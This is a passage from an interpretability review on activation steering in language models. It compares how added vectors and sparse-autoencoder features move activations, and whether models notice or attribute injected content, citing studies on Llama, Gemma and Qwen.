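The pull towards natural states could make an injection either weaker or more convincing. If the vector is too short to move the activation out of its basin, later layers may remove most of the vector's effect. If the vector moves the activation into a neighbouring basin, later layers may process the result much like an ordinary state with different content.

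Finlayson and colleagues found evidence of the second outcome in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where activations during refusals lay in one basin and activations during helpful answers lay in another. When the user asked why the sky is blue, moving only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse. Later tokens also tended to lie in that basin, without further injection. By then the refusal was also in the text, so the injected content had become context-derived, as "amphitheaters" did after a late injection in Claude.

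The distance to the next basin varies from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On general web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese in 77.9 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent at the best fixed strength. Injected-thought experiments normally use one strength for all tokens, so the same injection may stop short of the basin at one token and overshoot it at another.

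None of these results measure where models say injected content came from. Finlayson and colleagues did not ask the models about injections, and they removed nearly all the preceding text for many of their maps. It is plausible, but not established, that a model would be less likely to report a vector that ends in the middle of a natural basin.

### Straight lines through a curved set

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, but natural activations for related concepts can lie along a curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, with Monday next to Sunday and Tuesday. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 22 percent of the radius from the centre, far from the activation for any day.

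Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this straight route with one that follows the curve. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. If s(u) is the point at position u along the curve, the two routes from a start h₀ = s(u₀) to an end h₁ = s(u₁) are

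straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. At 50 points along each route, they replaced the model's activation with the point on the route and recorded the probabilities it gave to each answer. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day.

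They then measured how far each set of output probabilities was from the nearest one on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs, and averaged this distance over the route:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved route was about 2.8 times closer to normal on average. In the opposite test, Wurgaft and colleagues started from natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

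Increasing the injection strength may therefore make a state either more or less natural. A weak injection towards "Thursday" can leave the activation between natural states, a stronger one can bring it to a natural state, and an even stronger one can push it past that state. However, the experiment needs concepts with a known order, and nobody has found a comparable curve for a concept such as "bread". Wurgaft and colleagues also did not ask the model whether anything felt injected. Moving a model from "Monday" to "Thursday" by each route and then asking it about the source would show whether the curved route is harder to notice.

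### Adding a feature or setting its value

A researcher can inject a sparse-autoencoder feature in two ways. The autoencoder first computes how active feature k is in an activation h:

f_k = max(0, e_k · h + b_k)

where e_k is the direction it reads and b_k is a constant. Adding the feature means adding a fixed multiple c of its decoder direction d_k. Setting it to a value t means adding only the difference:

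adding: h ← h + c d_k

setting: h ← h + (t − f_k) d_k

Suppose a "bread" feature has a value of 0 at one token and 7 at another, where the text already mentions bread. Adding 10 raises the value equally at both tokens. Setting the value to 10 raises it by 10 at the first token but only 3 at the second, so the injection is smaller where the context already supplies the concept. Setting the value to zero removes the feature's contribution, which lets researchers test whether the model's behavior depends on it.

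Either method can also change other features. A feature whose reading direction overlaps with d_k may become active when the autoencoder reads the altered stream. Replacing the stream with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

In ordinary text, a feature for bread is rarely active alone. Features for food, baking, the word's grammatical role and the topic of the conversation may also be active. A contrastive-prompt vector includes many of these features, because they also differ between prompts about bread and prompts about other things. A single decoder direction leaves them out, so injecting it may create a combination of features that no text produces.

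*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested how much such combinations matter by building whole activations from features. The simplest version assigned the feature values of a real activation to randomly chosen features. The most elaborate one also reproduced geometric relations between the features. Whether the result behaved like a real activation depended on how rarely the strongest feature is active in text, the relative values of the features, and how similar the others were to the strongest one. But even the better imitations lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. This supports the idea that the other features active alongside a given feature matter, though GPT-2 is a small, old model and the researchers built complete activations instead of adding one feature to a real one.

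### What a feature's label predicts

A feature's label does not always predict what the feature does when a researcher strengthens it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is active when the model explains that it has no feelings. They expected the feature to control such disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's nature contained a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, 34.4 percent did, and the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead. In most replies, however, it soon began repeating phrases.

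Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got a clearer result with a related feature in Gemma-2-2B. When they subtracted it at a moderate strength, the share of answers written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 percent, and the text stayed coherent.

This creates a scoring problem for injected-thought experiments. If a researcher injects the Qwen feature labeled "AI disclaimer" and the model reports a thought about contemplation, a grader would mark the answer wrong, even though the answer may describe the feature's effect better than the label does. The researcher would have to check what the feature does at the chosen strength before deciding which answers are correct.

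### Features against random directions of the same size

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared one feature alone, three nearly perpendicular features together, and random directions. They asked the model about its interests and gave it practical tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. In Qwen, they chose strengths at which all three kinds of injection lengthened the activation by 50 to 58 percent and turned it by about 50 degrees.

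The table gives the share of damaged outputs at these matched sizes. For Qwen, it covers all six prompts and counts replies with meaningless placeholder codes where the content should be. For the other two models, it covers only the practical tasks and counts loops and other broken text.

| Model | Change | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | subtracted | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
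| Gemma-2-2B | added | 58.3% | – | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | subtracted | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

The direction of a disturbance therefore matters as well as its size. But most of the damage came from combining three features, and in Llama the difference between three features and one was within sampling error. Random directions also did some damage, reducing the variety of words in Qwen's replies by about a third. When the researchers added features in Llama instead of subtracting them, only the random directions produced broken text, in 2.5 percent of replies. The three features together still reduced the variety of words more, to 42 percent of normal, compared with 94 percent for random directions.

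Which features are subtracted also matters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted five other sets of three features in Qwen, matched for size, and none of the 360 replies contained placeholder codes. Subtracting these sets caused different damage, leaving 8 to 54 percent of replies too broken to pass the automatic check.

These results partly conflict with those of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found that a mixture of two directions had less effect than a single one. Injection size may explain part of the difference, since they examined the plateau around an activation while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used very large injections. The two studies also measured different effects. An injection could change later activations only moderately but still disrupt the computation that fills in a recipe's ingredients.

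Both studies support Ferrara's point that a random vector of equal length does not disturb a model to the same degree. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not ask the models to report injections, so nobody knows whether models also detect the most damaging combinations most often.

### Restarting an answer under feature steering

A model can also react to an injected feature without being asked about injections. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated feature at every token of the reply. They set each feature's strength so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

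In one reply, steering with a feature for body positions led Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the vector was still present. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of trials, compared with less than 1 percent for the smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

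The wording presents the injected content as the model's own error. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts of this kind, so their measure shows that the model rejects the content but does not show that it attributes the content to an outside source.

Most of this rejection can happen without access to the injected state. McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model, without steering, with the off-topic openings of steered replies. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same questions. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50 percent under steering. The model can therefore detect the problem by reading its own text, and the injection, if anything, makes detection less likely. Detection from the text would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

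The model's behaviour after a restart is harder to explain. Under continued steering, replies scored 8.7 for relevance with no prepared text, 30.4 when they continued a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 when they continued the model's own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The correction may simply be more persuasive than an ordinary passage, or it may trigger other internal processes.

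McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, whereas removing 26 matched random features did not reduce it. About half of the 26 were more active in on-topic text, so the group does not simply detect off-topic text.

In an independent project of 1,600 trials on Gemma-3-4B, a researcher looked for similar features behind reports of injected thoughts. Eleven features at layer 22, with labels related to self-monitoring, emotion and hedging, were more active when the model reported an injection than when it missed one. Removing all eleven did not reduce detection, which was 70 percent before and 75 percent after. Activating them without an injection lowered false reports from 49 to 35 percent. The features seem to accompany the reports without causing them. However, Gemma-3-4B's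 high false-positive rate makes it a poor model for studying detection, and the intervention changed only one layer and the last token. Eleven features may also be too few, since detection in the larger Gemma-3-27B depended on far more.

### Features compared with contrastive vectors

No study has compared sparse-autoencoder features with contrastive vectors on where a model says injected content came from. The closest comparison is an additional test by McKenzie and colleagues, who made vectors from the titles of random Wikipedia articles by recording the activation for each title and subtracting the average. With these vectors, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.6 percent of 278 trials (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.5 percent), close to the 3.8 percent for features. Because this range is wide and restarts depend largely on the visible text, the similar rates do not show that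 the model would be equally likely to say that the two kinds of injected content came from outside.

Mean differences and single sparse-autoencoder features can differ considerably as methods of steering. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried to make Gemma-2-9B answer in a required format without instructing it to. The mean difference produced valid JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6 percent of cases, and the best single feature did so in 43.9 percent. Another feature also labelled as relating to JSON never succeeded. For writing in lower case, the two methods were close, at 95.6 and 92.2 percent, although neither of the features Xie tested had a label about lower case.

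Xie also found that adding a feature at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word during mathematical reasoning. Reducing the strength after each token prevented this and produced better answers than the mean difference did. An experiment that adds a feature throughout the reply could cause the same repetition, which would keep the model from reporting a source.

A fair comparison would inject a "bread" feature and a contrastive "bread" vector at the same layer and tokens, with strengths chosen so that both make the model mention bread equally often in ordinary text. The experimenter could then ask the model whether the concept came from an injection, the prompt or its own intention. If the feature looks unnatural because the features that usually accompany it are missing, the model should attribute it to an injection more often than it does the contrastive vector. The experimenter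 could test that explanation directly with a third vector that adds the accompanying features to the "bread" feature.
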